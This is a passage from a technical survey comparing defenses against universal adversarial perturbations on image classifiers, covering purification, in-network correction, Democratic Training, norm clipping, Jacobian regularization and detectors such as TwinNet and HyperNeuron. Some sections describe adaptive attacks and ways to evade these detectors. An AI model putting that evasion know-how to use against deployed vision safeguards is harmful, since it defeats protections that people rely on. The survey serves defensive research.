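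Zhang and colleagues tested three cleaners against untargeted universal perturbations with a budget of 10, on five older ImageNet networks. The table shows the average fooling ratio for three attacks: the basic gradient method, a 2023 refinement that combines the gradients of several small batches, and their own. The first row gives the averages without a defense.

| Cleaner | Basic gradient attack | 2023 attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
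|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| JPEG | 67.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues' purifier | 49.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

JPEG compression had earlier succeeded on GoogLeNet, but it did little to stop the newest attack, which changed 89.6% of the network's labels with JPEG in place and 93.3% with no defense. The basic attack changed 64.6% with JPEG in place. With the purifier by Naseer and colleagues, the labels of about half of all images still changed, a much weaker result than the purifier's own paper reported.

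DiffPure did best, but its figures are hard to interpret because diffusion can change labels even on clean images. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it does. It may do so often, since the ratio stays between 36.0% and 41.0% across all five networks and all three attacks. If the perturbations caused most of these changes, stronger attacks and weaker networks should have produced higher ratios. DiffPure may therefore remove most of the perturbation but alter many images enough that the classifier still gets them wrong. Comparing its accuracy on clean and perturbed images would settle the question.

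One result suggests that a well-chosen fixed pattern can survive diffusion. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal perturbation that people add to their photographs so that AI image editors can't alter them properly. Here, the person trying to remove the pattern is the one who wants to misuse the photograph. The pattern remained highly effective after diffusion-based purification, and did as well as or better than patterns computed for each image separately. An image editor is a different target from a classifier, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it counts against the assumption that added noise will destroy any pattern that is the same on every image.

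## Can the perturbation be suppressed inside the classifier?

A perturbation that is barely visible in the pixels can cause large changes in a classifier's inner layers, and some defenses try to counter those changes there. Their designers disagree about what a universal perturbation does inside a network. Selective feature regeneration assumes that it disturbs some filters much more than others. Democratic Training assumes that it lets a few neurons dominate the rest, and norm clipping assumes that it makes some features unusually large. Jacobian regularization makes the most general assumption, that the network's outputs react too strongly to small changes in the pixels.

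### Some filters pass on more of the perturbation

At each position, a convolutional filter multiplies the input values by its weights and adds up the products. This operation is linear, so a perturbation r changes the output of a first-layer filter W by the same amount in every image x:

W ∗ (x + r) − W ∗ x = W ∗ r

where ∗ stands for applying the filter. In later layers the disturbance also depends on the image, because nonlinear functions come between the layers.

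Borkar and colleagues use a simple limit on the size of this disturbance:

largest change in the output ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

Here ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. The limit holds because the change in each output value is the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel, and no pixel changes by more than ‖r‖∞. For example, a filter with the weights 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 has ‖W‖₁ = 1.5, so a perturbation with ‖r‖∞ = 10 can change its output by at most 15. The output rises by the full 15 only where the pixels change by +10, −10, +10 and −10, matching the signs of the weights.

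Their ranking of CaffeNet's and GoogLeNet's first-layer filters by this sum agreed well with the largest disturbances they measured. To test how much the most exposed filters matter, they added a universal perturbation to 1,000 ImageNet training images, one per category, and masked the resulting disturbance in the top-ranked half of the first-layer filters.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with half the filters masked |
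|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

Masking half of the filters restored almost all of the lost accuracy. It also worked in most of the deeper layers tested, and on VGG-16 it always restored at least 84% of the clean accuracy. Exact masking requires the features of the clean image, which a defender doesn't have, so this is not yet a defense.

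The experiment also doesn't show how much the ranking contributes, because the paper gives no comparison with a randomly chosen half. The sum of a filter's weights can be misleading because it ignores how strongly the next layer uses the filter's output. In a network whose activation function only sets negative values to zero, dividing one filter's weights and bias by ten and multiplying the next layer's matching weights by ten would leave the predictions unchanged but move the filter down the ranking.

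### Selective feature regeneration

Borkar and colleagues approximate the masking without the clean image by inserting small trainable blocks, called feature regeneration units, into the classifier. Each unit takes the outputs of the most exposed half of the filters in one layer and returns corrected versions. The outputs of the other half pass through unchanged.

A unit has four convolutional layers and a shortcut connection from its input to its output. The first and last layers use 1×1 filters, which combine the outputs of different filters at a single position, and the middle two use 3×3 filters, which also take in neighboring positions.

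Training changes the units' weights but not the classifier's. Part of the method's appeal is that the units have up to 90% fewer weights than the classifier. They are trained on clean and perturbed images with the classifier's usual loss and the correct labels. A unit does not have to reproduce the clean features exactly, as long as the later layers produce the right label.

The researchers used at most six units per network. On GoogLeNet, two units were enough for a restoration accuracy of 97%, and adding more made no significant difference. VGG-16 reached 91% with two units and 96.2% with six, then declined slightly with more, possibly because of overfitting.

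The units also need many training perturbations. Borkar and colleagues computed 25 with the original algorithm and made 2,000 synthetic ones by repeating this update, starting from v = 0:

v ← α · u + (1 − α) · v

Each step picks u at random from the 25 real perturbations and α at random between 0 and 1. The process stops once the ℓ2 norm of v exceeds that of the smallest real perturbation. Because every step takes an average, no pixel change can exceed the budget, so the method doesn't need the extra checks in Akhtar and colleagues' random walk.

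However, averaging patterns that point in different directions produces a pattern with a smaller norm. For example, mixing 90% of one pattern with 10% of a perpendicular pattern of equal norm gives only 91% of that norm. If the 25 real perturbations are nearly perpendicular and have similar norms, the process will usually stop only when a single pattern makes up almost the whole mixture. The 2,000 synthetic perturbations would then be mostly slight variations on the original 25, making the training set less diverse than its size suggests.

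### Results of regeneration on static perturbations

The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and new perturbations of size 10, computed on the undefended networks. The last column gives the defense's gain in restoration score as a share of the gap between the undefended score and 1.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no defense | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, with regeneration | Restoration accuracy | Distance covered |
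|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | 0.976 | 94% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 0.967 | 91% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 0.970 | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | 0.963 | 88% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% | 0.982 | 95% |

Accuracy under attack came within about three points of the original clean accuracy on every network, including VGG-16, where the PRN had barely helped. Solving the restoration formula for clean accuracy shows that the defense lowers accuracy on clean images by about two points on VGG-16, by less than one point on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, and not at all on ResNet-152.

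Regeneration also tolerated larger perturbations much better than the PRN. On CaffeNet, with units trained only at size 10, restoration accuracy was 0.952 at size 15, 0.896 at size 20 and 0.854 at size 25. If clean accuracy stays at the value implied by the first test, these scores correspond to accuracies under attack of about 51%, 45% and 40%. The PRN's accuracy was about 12% at size 15. This may be because regeneration corrects the features at several depths, so later units can remove some of the perturbation that earlier units leave behind.

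The units, which had been trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, were less effective against perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm. Restoration accuracy fell to 0.876 on VGG-16 and to 0.912 on GoogLeNet, where the PRN scored 0.971. The defense still covered 59% of the distance on VGG-16, its worst case, and 89% on CaffeNet, its best. Borkar and colleagues also report good results against several universal attack methods that were not used in training.

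On ResNet-152, the researchers compared regeneration with feature denoising, a 2019 method by Xie and colleagues that smooths every feature map and retrains the whole network on image-specific perturbations. Denoising scored 0.819 and regeneration scored 0.982, which correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 78%, averaged over clean and perturbed images. The denoising network scored between 0.813 and 0.819 under every universal attack they used, so the perturbations seem to have done little damage. Most of the difference between the methods probably comes from clean images.

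### Democratic Training and the entropy of a layer

Democratic Training, the 2025 fine-tuning method by Sun and colleagues, relies on the drop in a late layer's entropy when a universal perturbation is present. Unlike regeneration, it does not require universal perturbations to train on.

Sun and colleagues turn the activations a(1), …, a(n) of a layer's n neurons into the proportions that enter the entropy formula, −Σ p(k) · log p(k), as follows:

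p(k) = exp(a(k)) / Σ exp(a(j))

With four equally active neurons, each proportion is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one activation rises by 3, that neuron's proportion becomes 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.53.

The late ResNet-50 layer they measured has 2,048 neurons, so its entropy can't exceed 7.6. Its entropy is 7.1 on clean images, equivalent to about 1,200 equally active neurons, and 5.6 under attack, equivalent to about 270.

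The effect builds up with depth. In the early layers, the entropy was about the same with and without the perturbation. In the middle layers, it fell for some perturbed images, but clean and perturbed images still overlapped. They separated clearly only in the deep layers. Sun and colleagues also fed the perturbation to the network without any image. In the deep layers, the perturbation alone had much lower entropy than clean images, and the entropy of perturbed images had moved towards that lower level. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is responding mainly to the perturbation.

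The fine-tuning works like standard adversarial training with some clean images mixed in, except that the perturbation for each image lowers the entropy of a late layer instead of raising the classification loss. Each step moves every pixel by a quarter of the budget, or 2.5 for a budget of 10. With x′ as the low-entropy version of image x, the loss is:

α · L(x′, y) + (1 − α) · L(x, y)

where α sets the weight of the low-entropy images.

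Sun and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations of size 10 for eight randomly chosen labels per network. The table gives the results for perturbations computed on the original networks.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Targeted success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73% | 13.4% → 61.7% | 71.4% → 0.2% |
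| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70% | 6.7% → 43.1% | 70.1% → 7.7% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 69% | 19.5% → 54.9% | 58.4% → 0.4% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99% | 3.5% → 89.4% | 99.7% → 0.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 85% | 5.9% → 71.5% | 84.2% → 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT satellite images | 89% | 23.6% → 78.6% | 78.4% → 4.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 15.4% → 86.0% | 93.3% → 3.1% |
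| Average | 83% | 12.6% → 69.3% | 79.4% → 2.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by about two points on average, and by four at most. On average, the repaired networks were still about 11 points less accurate under attack than on clean images.

The repaired ResNet-50's accuracy fell as the perturbation grew, from 69.9% at size 5 to 61.7% at size 10 and 36.4% at size 15. At size 15, the attack produced its target label on 11.5% of images.

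### Does low entropy cause the errors?

Two further experiments suggest that the entropy explanation is incomplete, even though the fine-tuning works.

The first used untargeted perturbations. On VGG-19, entropy did not distinguish the perturbed images from clean ones, yet the perturbations fooled the undefended network on 94.3% of images. Across six networks, Democratic Training still lowered the average fooling ratio from 90.7% to 30.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 62.6%.

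Sun and colleagues describe their defense as less effective against non-targeted attacks than against targeted ones, but the two scores measure different things. The 30.0% includes every change of label, while targeted success includes only changes to the target label. The same six networks' accuracy under attack was 66.5% for targeted perturbations, only four points higher than for non-targeted ones. VGG-19 was again the weakest, with 55.9% of its labels still changing.

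In the second experiment, they added a term to the attack that kept the entropy high. One perturbation made this way for ResNet-50 gave images an average entropy of 7.07, practically the same as that of clean images. On the undefended network, it still produced the target label on 75.9% of images, about as often as the perturbation made without the extra term.

A universal perturbation can therefore work without lowering the entropy in the layer where the defense measures it. The network fine-tuned on low-entropy images also resisted this perturbation, assigning the target label to almost no images. It must have learned something more general than how to handle low entropy, perhaps ordinary robustness to small changes in its late layers. Fine-tuning another network on images changed to raise the entropy instead would help show whether the direction of the entropy change matters.

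### Norm clipping was built for patches

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different kind of attack, the universal patch. The patch covers a small part of the image, and the attacker can set the pixels there to any values.

The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50 produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the image, and the network averages them before assigning a label. Each vector depends mostly on the pixels near its position, so a patch strongly affects only a few of them. These few can change the label only by outweighing all the others in the average, which they can do if they are very long. In the final layer of ResNet-50, the largest change a patch caused in any vector was about 3.4 times the average length of the clean vectors.

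Norm clipping shortens the longest vectors. For each feature vector z on the grid, it computes:

new z = (z / ‖z‖) · min( ‖z‖, α · m )

Here m is the average length of the vectors on the grid, and α is usually between 1.0 and 1.1. If m is 10 and α is 1.1, a vector of length 34 shrinks to length 11 and keeps its direction. The method has no weights to train, and Yu and colleagues insert it after many of the network's blocks.

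Clipping worked well against patches. On ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 59.5%, even though the attacker computed the patches on the network with clipping in place. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, replaces the cutoff with a function whose output for a longer vector is never longer than its output for a shorter one.

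A universal perturbation in the sense used here covers the whole image, which removes the contrast in vector length that clipping depends on. If a perturbation triples the length of every vector from 10 to 30, the average also rises to 30 and the limit to 33, so the method clips nothing. The designers state that the unusually long vectors occur only when the perturbation is confined to a small area. Consistent with this, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4% when they stretched the patch to span more than 44% of the image's width without changing its area.

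### A comparison on the same perturbations

Sun and colleagues tested norm-based methods and selective feature regeneration against their full-image targeted perturbations. The table gives averages over six networks, again for static attacks. The first and last rows average the individual results for the first six networks above, assuming that the published averages for the other methods cover the same six.

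| Defense | Accuracy under attack | Targeted success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 77.0% | none |
| Norm clipping | 15.0% | 55.9% | −7.3 points |
| Norm suppression | 14.9% | 62.3% | −1.3 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| Democratic Training | 66.5% | 2.6% | −2.2 points |

The norm-based methods stopped some images from receiving the attacker's label, but accuracy under attack rose by only about three points, so most of those images still received a wrong label. The methods may still be good defenses against patches. Democratic Training seems to work against both kinds of attack, since Sun and colleagues also found it effective against small patches.

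Targeted attacks succeeded least often against Regeneration, but it was about 20 points less accurate than Democratic Training. In its designers' own tests, Regeneration's accuracy under attack was within about three points of its clean accuracy, but here the gap is more than 30 points.

One likely reason is the difference in attacks. The units learn from perturbations made with the original image-by-image algorithm, which is designed only to change labels. Sun and colleagues used a newer gradient-based attack that targets a particular label and may produce quite different patterns. The amount of training may also matter. Borkar and colleagues trained their units for four passes over all of ImageNet, while Democratic Training uses at most 5% of a training set. If the regeneration units were trained on the same small set, the comparison favors a method designed for little data.

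### Jacobian regularization

All the methods above look for a particular sign of the perturbation. Jacobian regularization instead makes the network less sensitive to any small change in its input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes that gives the rate at which each of the network's outputs changes with each pixel of x. For a small perturbation v:

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + J(x) · v

where f(x) now stands for the vector of outputs instead of the final label. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used this approximation for an attack. It looks for a single v that the Jacobian of a hidden layer amplifies as much as possible, and this v then works as a universal perturbation.

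*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) turns the idea into a defense by deriving upper bounds on what a universal perturbation can do. In simple form, for N images:

Σ ‖J(xᵢ) · v‖² ≤ ‖v‖² · Σ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²

The norm of v is its ℓ2 norm, and the norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm. If the Jacobians are small on most images, no single small pattern can change the outputs much on all of them. The defender therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

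L(x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the full Jacobian would take a separate backward pass for each category. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a cheaper estimate, which adds up the outputs with random weights and computes the gradient of that one sum. A single random choice per training step is enough in practice.

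The bound doesn't distinguish universal perturbations from image-specific ones. Suppose a network has two input pixels and one output, and its slopes are (3, 0) on each of two images. A perturbation of (1, 0) changes the output by 3 on each image, so the sum of squares is 18, which equals the bound. If the slopes are (3, 0) on one image and (0, 3) on the other, the bound is still 18, but no single perturbation of length 1 can produce a sum above 9. The penalty is the same in both cases, although a universal perturbation can produce twice the sum of squares in the first.

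Like standard adversarial training, the method is therefore partly directed at sensitivity that only an image-specific attacker could exploit. It was originally used to defend against such attackers. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the penalty in a second round of training, after ordinary training, and reported high robustness to several image-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both that paper and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that adding the penalty to adversarial training improved robustness further.

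Against universal perturbations, the 2021 paper reports up to four times the robustness of an ordinary network while maintaining performance on clean images. But the tests used LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small grayscale images of digits and clothing. The perturbation sizes were 0.15 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 to 51 out of 255. The linear approximation behind the bound may be poor for changes that large, so the measured robustness is better evidence for the method than the bound is. A follow-up by Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, uses ensembles of networks to reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Neither result is much evidence about ImageNet networks.

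### Newer work on inner layers

Democratic Training appears to be the only in-network defense from 2025 or 2026 designed specifically against universal perturbations of images. Outside images, *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) reports accuracy about 20% higher than an undefended network's.

Some defenses built for adversarial examples in general might also help. MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies networks that have already been through adversarial training, removing small variations of a feature around its average value. If a feature averages 2.0 and an image gives 2.1, the method might reset it to 2.0 but leave a value of 5.0 alone. Norm clipping does nearly the opposite, leaving small values unchanged and cutting large ones. MeanSparse reduced the success of attacks with little effect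 on the network's usefulness. But if a universal perturbation works by adding a few strong features, as Sun and colleagues argue, MeanSparse could leave them in place.

It is also unclear whether any of these methods suits vision transformers. Borkar and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and Sun and colleagues leave transformers to future work. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) looked for neurons that are among the most important for perturbed images but not for clean ones. There were few in the first three layers, but they made up 30% to 40% of the most important neurons in the middle layers, and their share fell sharply in the last one or two. The study concerns adversarial perturbations in general, but if universal ones spread in the same way, a defender would have the fewest neurons to correct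 in the early layers, where regeneration begins. A defense that uses only the last layer, as Democratic Training does, might have less signal to use.

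## Can perturbed images be detected?

A detector only has to decide whether an image carries a perturbation, which is simpler than recovering the right label, as a cleaner or a correction unit must. If the detector finds a perturbation, the system can reject the image, warn an operator or pass the image to a rectifier.

### Why a fixed pattern might be easy to find

A universal perturbation, unlike an image-specific one, adds the same signal to every image. Finding a weak but known signal is a standard problem in signal processing. Goel and Moulin's *Random Ensemble of Locally Optimum Detectors for Detection of Adversarial Examples* treats a perturbation as a watermark, a faint pattern added to an image so that a detector can later test for it.

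The simplest test is to correlate the image x with the pattern v. The defender subtracts the average image from x, multiplies each pixel of the result by the matching pixel of v, and adds up the products. Suppose the images are grayscale, with 10,000 pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 60, and the pattern changes every pixel by +10 or −10. On clean images, the sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of 60,000. Adding the pattern raises the sum by 10,000 × 10², or one million, which is almost 17 standard deviations.

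The test works much less well if the attacker switches to another pattern, since universal perturbations for the same network can be nearly perpendicular. In the illustration, a second pattern whose normalized inner product with the first is 0.1 raises the sum by only 100,000, or 1.7 standard deviations, and about one clean image in 20 exceeds that by chance. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) noted that regularities might help detection, but that many universal perturbations have little in common. A detector therefore has to learn something that many patterns share, or store many patterns.

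### The cosine-transform detector

Akhtar and colleagues trained their detector to find what universal perturbations have in common. It examines what the PRN removes from an image:

1. Pass the image x through the PRN and subtract the output R(x) from x.
2. Convert the difference to grayscale and compute its discrete cosine transform, which gives the strength of each wave pattern in it.
3. Take the logarithm of the absolute value of each coefficient.
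4. Give the results to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, here clean and perturbed images.

A perfect PRN would leave a difference of zero for a clean image and exactly v for a perturbed one. The real PRN also alters clean images slightly, so the support vector machine has to distinguish between two kinds of faint differences. Taking the absolute value discards the sign of each wave, which may help the detector treat two patterns with a similar texture as alike even if their pixels don't match.

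The table gives the detector's accuracy on the PRN's half-perturbed test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

| Network | ℓ2 test, ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ test, ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 test, ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞ test, ℓ2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 81.3% |
| CaffeNet | 98.1% | 97.8% | 84.2% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 98.6% | 92.5% | 98.1% |

Accuracy was high when the training and test perturbations had the same type of norm. When the norms differed, it fell to 81.3% on GoogLeNet and 84.2% on CaffeNet, but hardly changed on VGG-F.

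Akhtar and colleagues attribute the 81.3% to the faintness of GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations, which had an average ℓ2 norm of about 2,400, compared with 2,850 for the other two networks. Faintness can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector had trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of only 2,000 and recognized new ones of that size with 94.6% accuracy. The ℓ∞ perturbations probably also differed in texture from the ones it trained on. The result casts doubt on the researchers' expectation that stronger perturbations are easier to detect.

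The 81.3% figure also doesn't show how many perturbed images the detector missed. In the ℓ2 test, the detector misclassified 5.4% of all images, so it flagged at most 10.8% of the clean ones. If it flagged clean images at the same rate in the ℓ∞ test, it must have missed at least 27% of the perturbed images. Yet the full system had a defense rate of 94.3%, slightly above the 93.8% from rectifying every image. If these figures are consistent, rectification would have made little difference to most of the missed images, perhaps because the perturbation had not fooled the classifier.

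These attacks were all static. Akhtar and colleagues did not try to evade the detector, and they recommended keeping it secret.

### One template for each target label

The template detector in Goel and Moulin (2020), *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, stores many patterns. It is a refined form of the correlation test for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. It divides a grayscale image into tiles of 8×8 pixels and computes:

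T(x) = max over labels t of Σᵢ h(t, i)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (xᵢ − μ)

Here xᵢ is tile i of the image, and h(t, i) is tile i of the average perturbation aimed at label t. μ is the average clean tile, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the pixels in a clean tile vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives less weight to variation that is common in natural images, such as a gradual change in brightness. The detector flags the image if T exceeds a threshold.

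The formula comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the image is with and without a perturbation. For a very weak perturbation, the logarithm of this ratio is approximately proportional to the correlation. The detector takes the largest value over all labels because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants. Goel and Moulin estimated the templates, then fine-tuned them on clean and perturbed images.

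Three detectors were compared on test sets in which half the images were perturbed. The comparison used 500 targeted perturbations per network for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. On three ImageNet networks, the template detector was 95.3% to 98.1% accurate, the PRN's detector was 94.0% to 97.9% accurate, and the third was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

This third detector follows *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). It uses principal component analysis to describe each image by its position along the main directions in which images vary, then classifies the result with a support vector machine. It had worked well on face images, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that complex detectors were unnecessary. Goel and Moulin point out that the earlier tests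 used only untargeted perturbations, which push images towards just a few labels, so the perturbations may have been less diverse. Photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects also vary more than faces do.

*Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that the template detector outperforms the PRN's detector and runs at least 100 times as fast.

Goel and Moulin describe separate training and test images but no separate test perturbations, so the detectors had probably trained on the patterns used in the test. They also scaled the perturbations down to see whether weaker ones could fool the classifier without being flagged, but didn't compute new ones to evade the detector.

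### TwinNet's shadow classifier

*TwinNet* (Ruan and Dai, 2018) detects perturbed images by comparing the outputs of two networks, the original classifier and a "shadow classifier", instead of looking for the perturbation itself. The shadow classifier shares the original's feature-extraction layers but has its own final layers, which are trained to give any image, perturbed or not, the label that the original classifier would give to the perturbed version of that image.

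Suppose a universal perturbation makes the original classifier label a dog as a bird. The shadow classifier learns to label both the clean and the perturbed dog as a bird. The two classifiers therefore give different labels for the clean image but the same label for the perturbed one, so matching labels suggest that an image has been perturbed.

TwinNet measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of output probabilities. With three categories, the original classifier might assign probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to the clean image of the dog, and the shadow classifier (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The cosine is then 0.11, below TwinNet's threshold of 0.45, and the image passes. If both networks assign (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to the perturbed image, the cosine is 1 and TwinNet flags it.

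Ruan and Dai tested TwinNet with six networks on ten ImageNet categories, using one published perturbation per network from the original algorithm. TwinNet detected between 66.6% and 76.8% of the perturbed images, averaging 72.7%, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones. When they attacked GoogLeNet with perturbations computed on the five other networks, the detection rate averaged 70.3%, and the lowest was 58.8%.

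These results are weaker than the paper's headline claim suggests. TwinNet missed more than a quarter of the perturbed images, even though the main test seems to have used the same patterns as the training. The paper reports that TwinNet cut the fooling ratio on CaffeNet from 93.3% to 29.8%, but 29.8% is the share of perturbed images that it failed to flag.

Ruan and Dai argue that an attacker would struggle to fool both networks at once, but did not test such an attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already described a successful attack of this kind against a different detector attached to a classifier's inner layers.

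### Unusually active neurons

Zhang (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images*, found that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images act like noise to them. If so, a perturbation should make some neurons unusually active whatever the image shows. HyperNeuron, the detector in Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looks for such neurons in one layer of the classifier:

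1. Average each feature map in the layer, so that every filter contributes a single number.
2. Subtract that number's mean over clean images and divide by its standard deviation. The result is called a z-score.
3. Average the highest z-scores and flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

For example, if a filter's output averages 0.40 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.05, an image that raises it to 0.60 has a z-score of 4. Averaging each feature map first also saves memory. The raw activations of 100 images in a single layer can take up 22 gigabytes, while the averages take up 0.6 megabytes.

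Co and colleagues tested HyperNeuron on a ResNet-50 that classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They measured normal activity on 50,000 training images and evaluated the detector on 50,000 others. They chose which layers to monitor using attacks designed to raise the activity of a particular layer. A middle layer worked best for full-image perturbations and the last block for patches, so the complete detector monitors both. They set each threshold to flag about 5% of clean images.

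The full-image attacks included targeted, untargeted, and transferred perturbations, and Perlin noise, a texture from computer graphics. On average, they made the undefended network misclassify 80.3% of images. With HyperNeuron, 13.5% of perturbed images were misclassified and not flagged. Accuracy on clean images fell to 72.9%, counting rejected images as errors. The detector added 0.86 milliseconds per image to a classification time of 1.18 milliseconds. It also did very well on a network that finds advertisements on web pages, but that test used only 225 screenshots.

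Co and colleagues compared the 13.5% with error rates of 29.8% for selective feature regeneration and 48.7% for a network trained with single-step adversarial training. The comparison favors HyperNeuron because rejecting an image counts as a success. Selective feature regeneration gives the correct label for about 70% of perturbed images, while HyperNeuron rejects most of them without giving a label.

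Unlike the designers of the PRN's detector, the template detector and TwinNet, Co and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. Their attack on the middle-layer version adds a penalty for unusual activity to the usual loss:

maximize over v: Σ [ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) − Σⱼ max(0, Mⱼ(xᵢ + v) − μⱼ) ]

where Mⱼ is the average of feature map j and μⱼ is its mean on clean images. This attack recovered an average of 53% of the success that an ordinary attack has on the undefended network. The static attacks kept only about 18% of theirs against the same version, although the two averages cover different sets of attacks. The adaptive perturbations were also noticeably weaker on the undefended network, so the attacker had to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection.

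The detector uses only the highest z-scores, while the penalty adds up all excess activity without dividing by the standard deviation. An attacker might recover more by penalizing the detector's actual score and varying the strength of the penalty. A detector based on the entropy of a late layer, the signal used in Democratic Training, would have a similar weakness, since Sun and colleagues found a successful perturbation that left this entropy almost unchanged.

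### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent detectors use CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on 1,999 clean and 8,000 perturbed images of faces. "Universal" in their title means the detector should recognize many kinds of attack. The detector was about 99.8% accurate on eight attacks, but all of them were image-specific, and the researchers did not try to evade it.

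Two detectors also use networks trained on images and text. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), Krakover, Levi and colleagues found that even imperceptible perturbations shift CLIP's representation of an image in a recognizable way, so their detector needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD perturbations and reports strong results on four other attacks. It also tests the detector against an attacker who knows it, but none of the paper's attacks is a universal perturbation.

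Wang and Li (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, train a detector on artificial noise meant to cover the range that attacks produce. They report that it detects unseen gradient-based, generated and physical attacks. *SpaNN* (2025) was tested on a universal attack and detected it well, but that attack was a 50×50-pixel patch. These results don't show how well a detector handles a universal perturbation that covers the whole image.

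*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes a simpler detector that measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. On one photograph of peppers, PGD with a budget of 16 roughly doubled this measure, and a single-step attack increased it four- to fivefold. A smooth perturbation of the same size changed it by less than 1%. An attacker could therefore try to evade this detector by searching only for smooth universal perturbations.

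### How many flags would be correct?

Tests in which half of the images are perturbed make detectors look more useful than they would be where attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 of a million incoming images are perturbed, and that a detector makes errors on 1.5% of each kind:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1,000 | 985 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 14,985 |

Only 985 of the 15,970 flags, or about 6%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of clean images. The 5% false-alarm rate that Co and colleagues set for each layer would produce about 50,000 false alarms, and at most 2% of the flags would be correct.

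If an attacker puts a sticker on a camera lens, however, every image from that camera is perturbed, and the defender could combine evidence from many of them. Averaging 100 unrelated images reduces their natural variation tenfold but leaves the sticker's fixed pattern at full strength. The detectors described here don't do this, because they score each image separately.

When false alarms are common, sending flagged images through the PRN preserves far more correct answers than rejecting them. GoogLeNet classifies 69.3% of clean images correctly, so rejecting the 14,985 clean images in the illustration would lose about 10,400 correct answers. The PRN lowers clean accuracy by up to 2%, so sending the same images through it would add at most about 300 errors. The PRN could also recover the correct label for many of the 985 perturbed images.

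This doesn't save computation, because the detector needs the PRN's output for every image. Rejection is still the safer choice when a wrong answer would be dangerous and the rectifier may fail to undo the perturbation, as with the PRN and perturbations of size 15.

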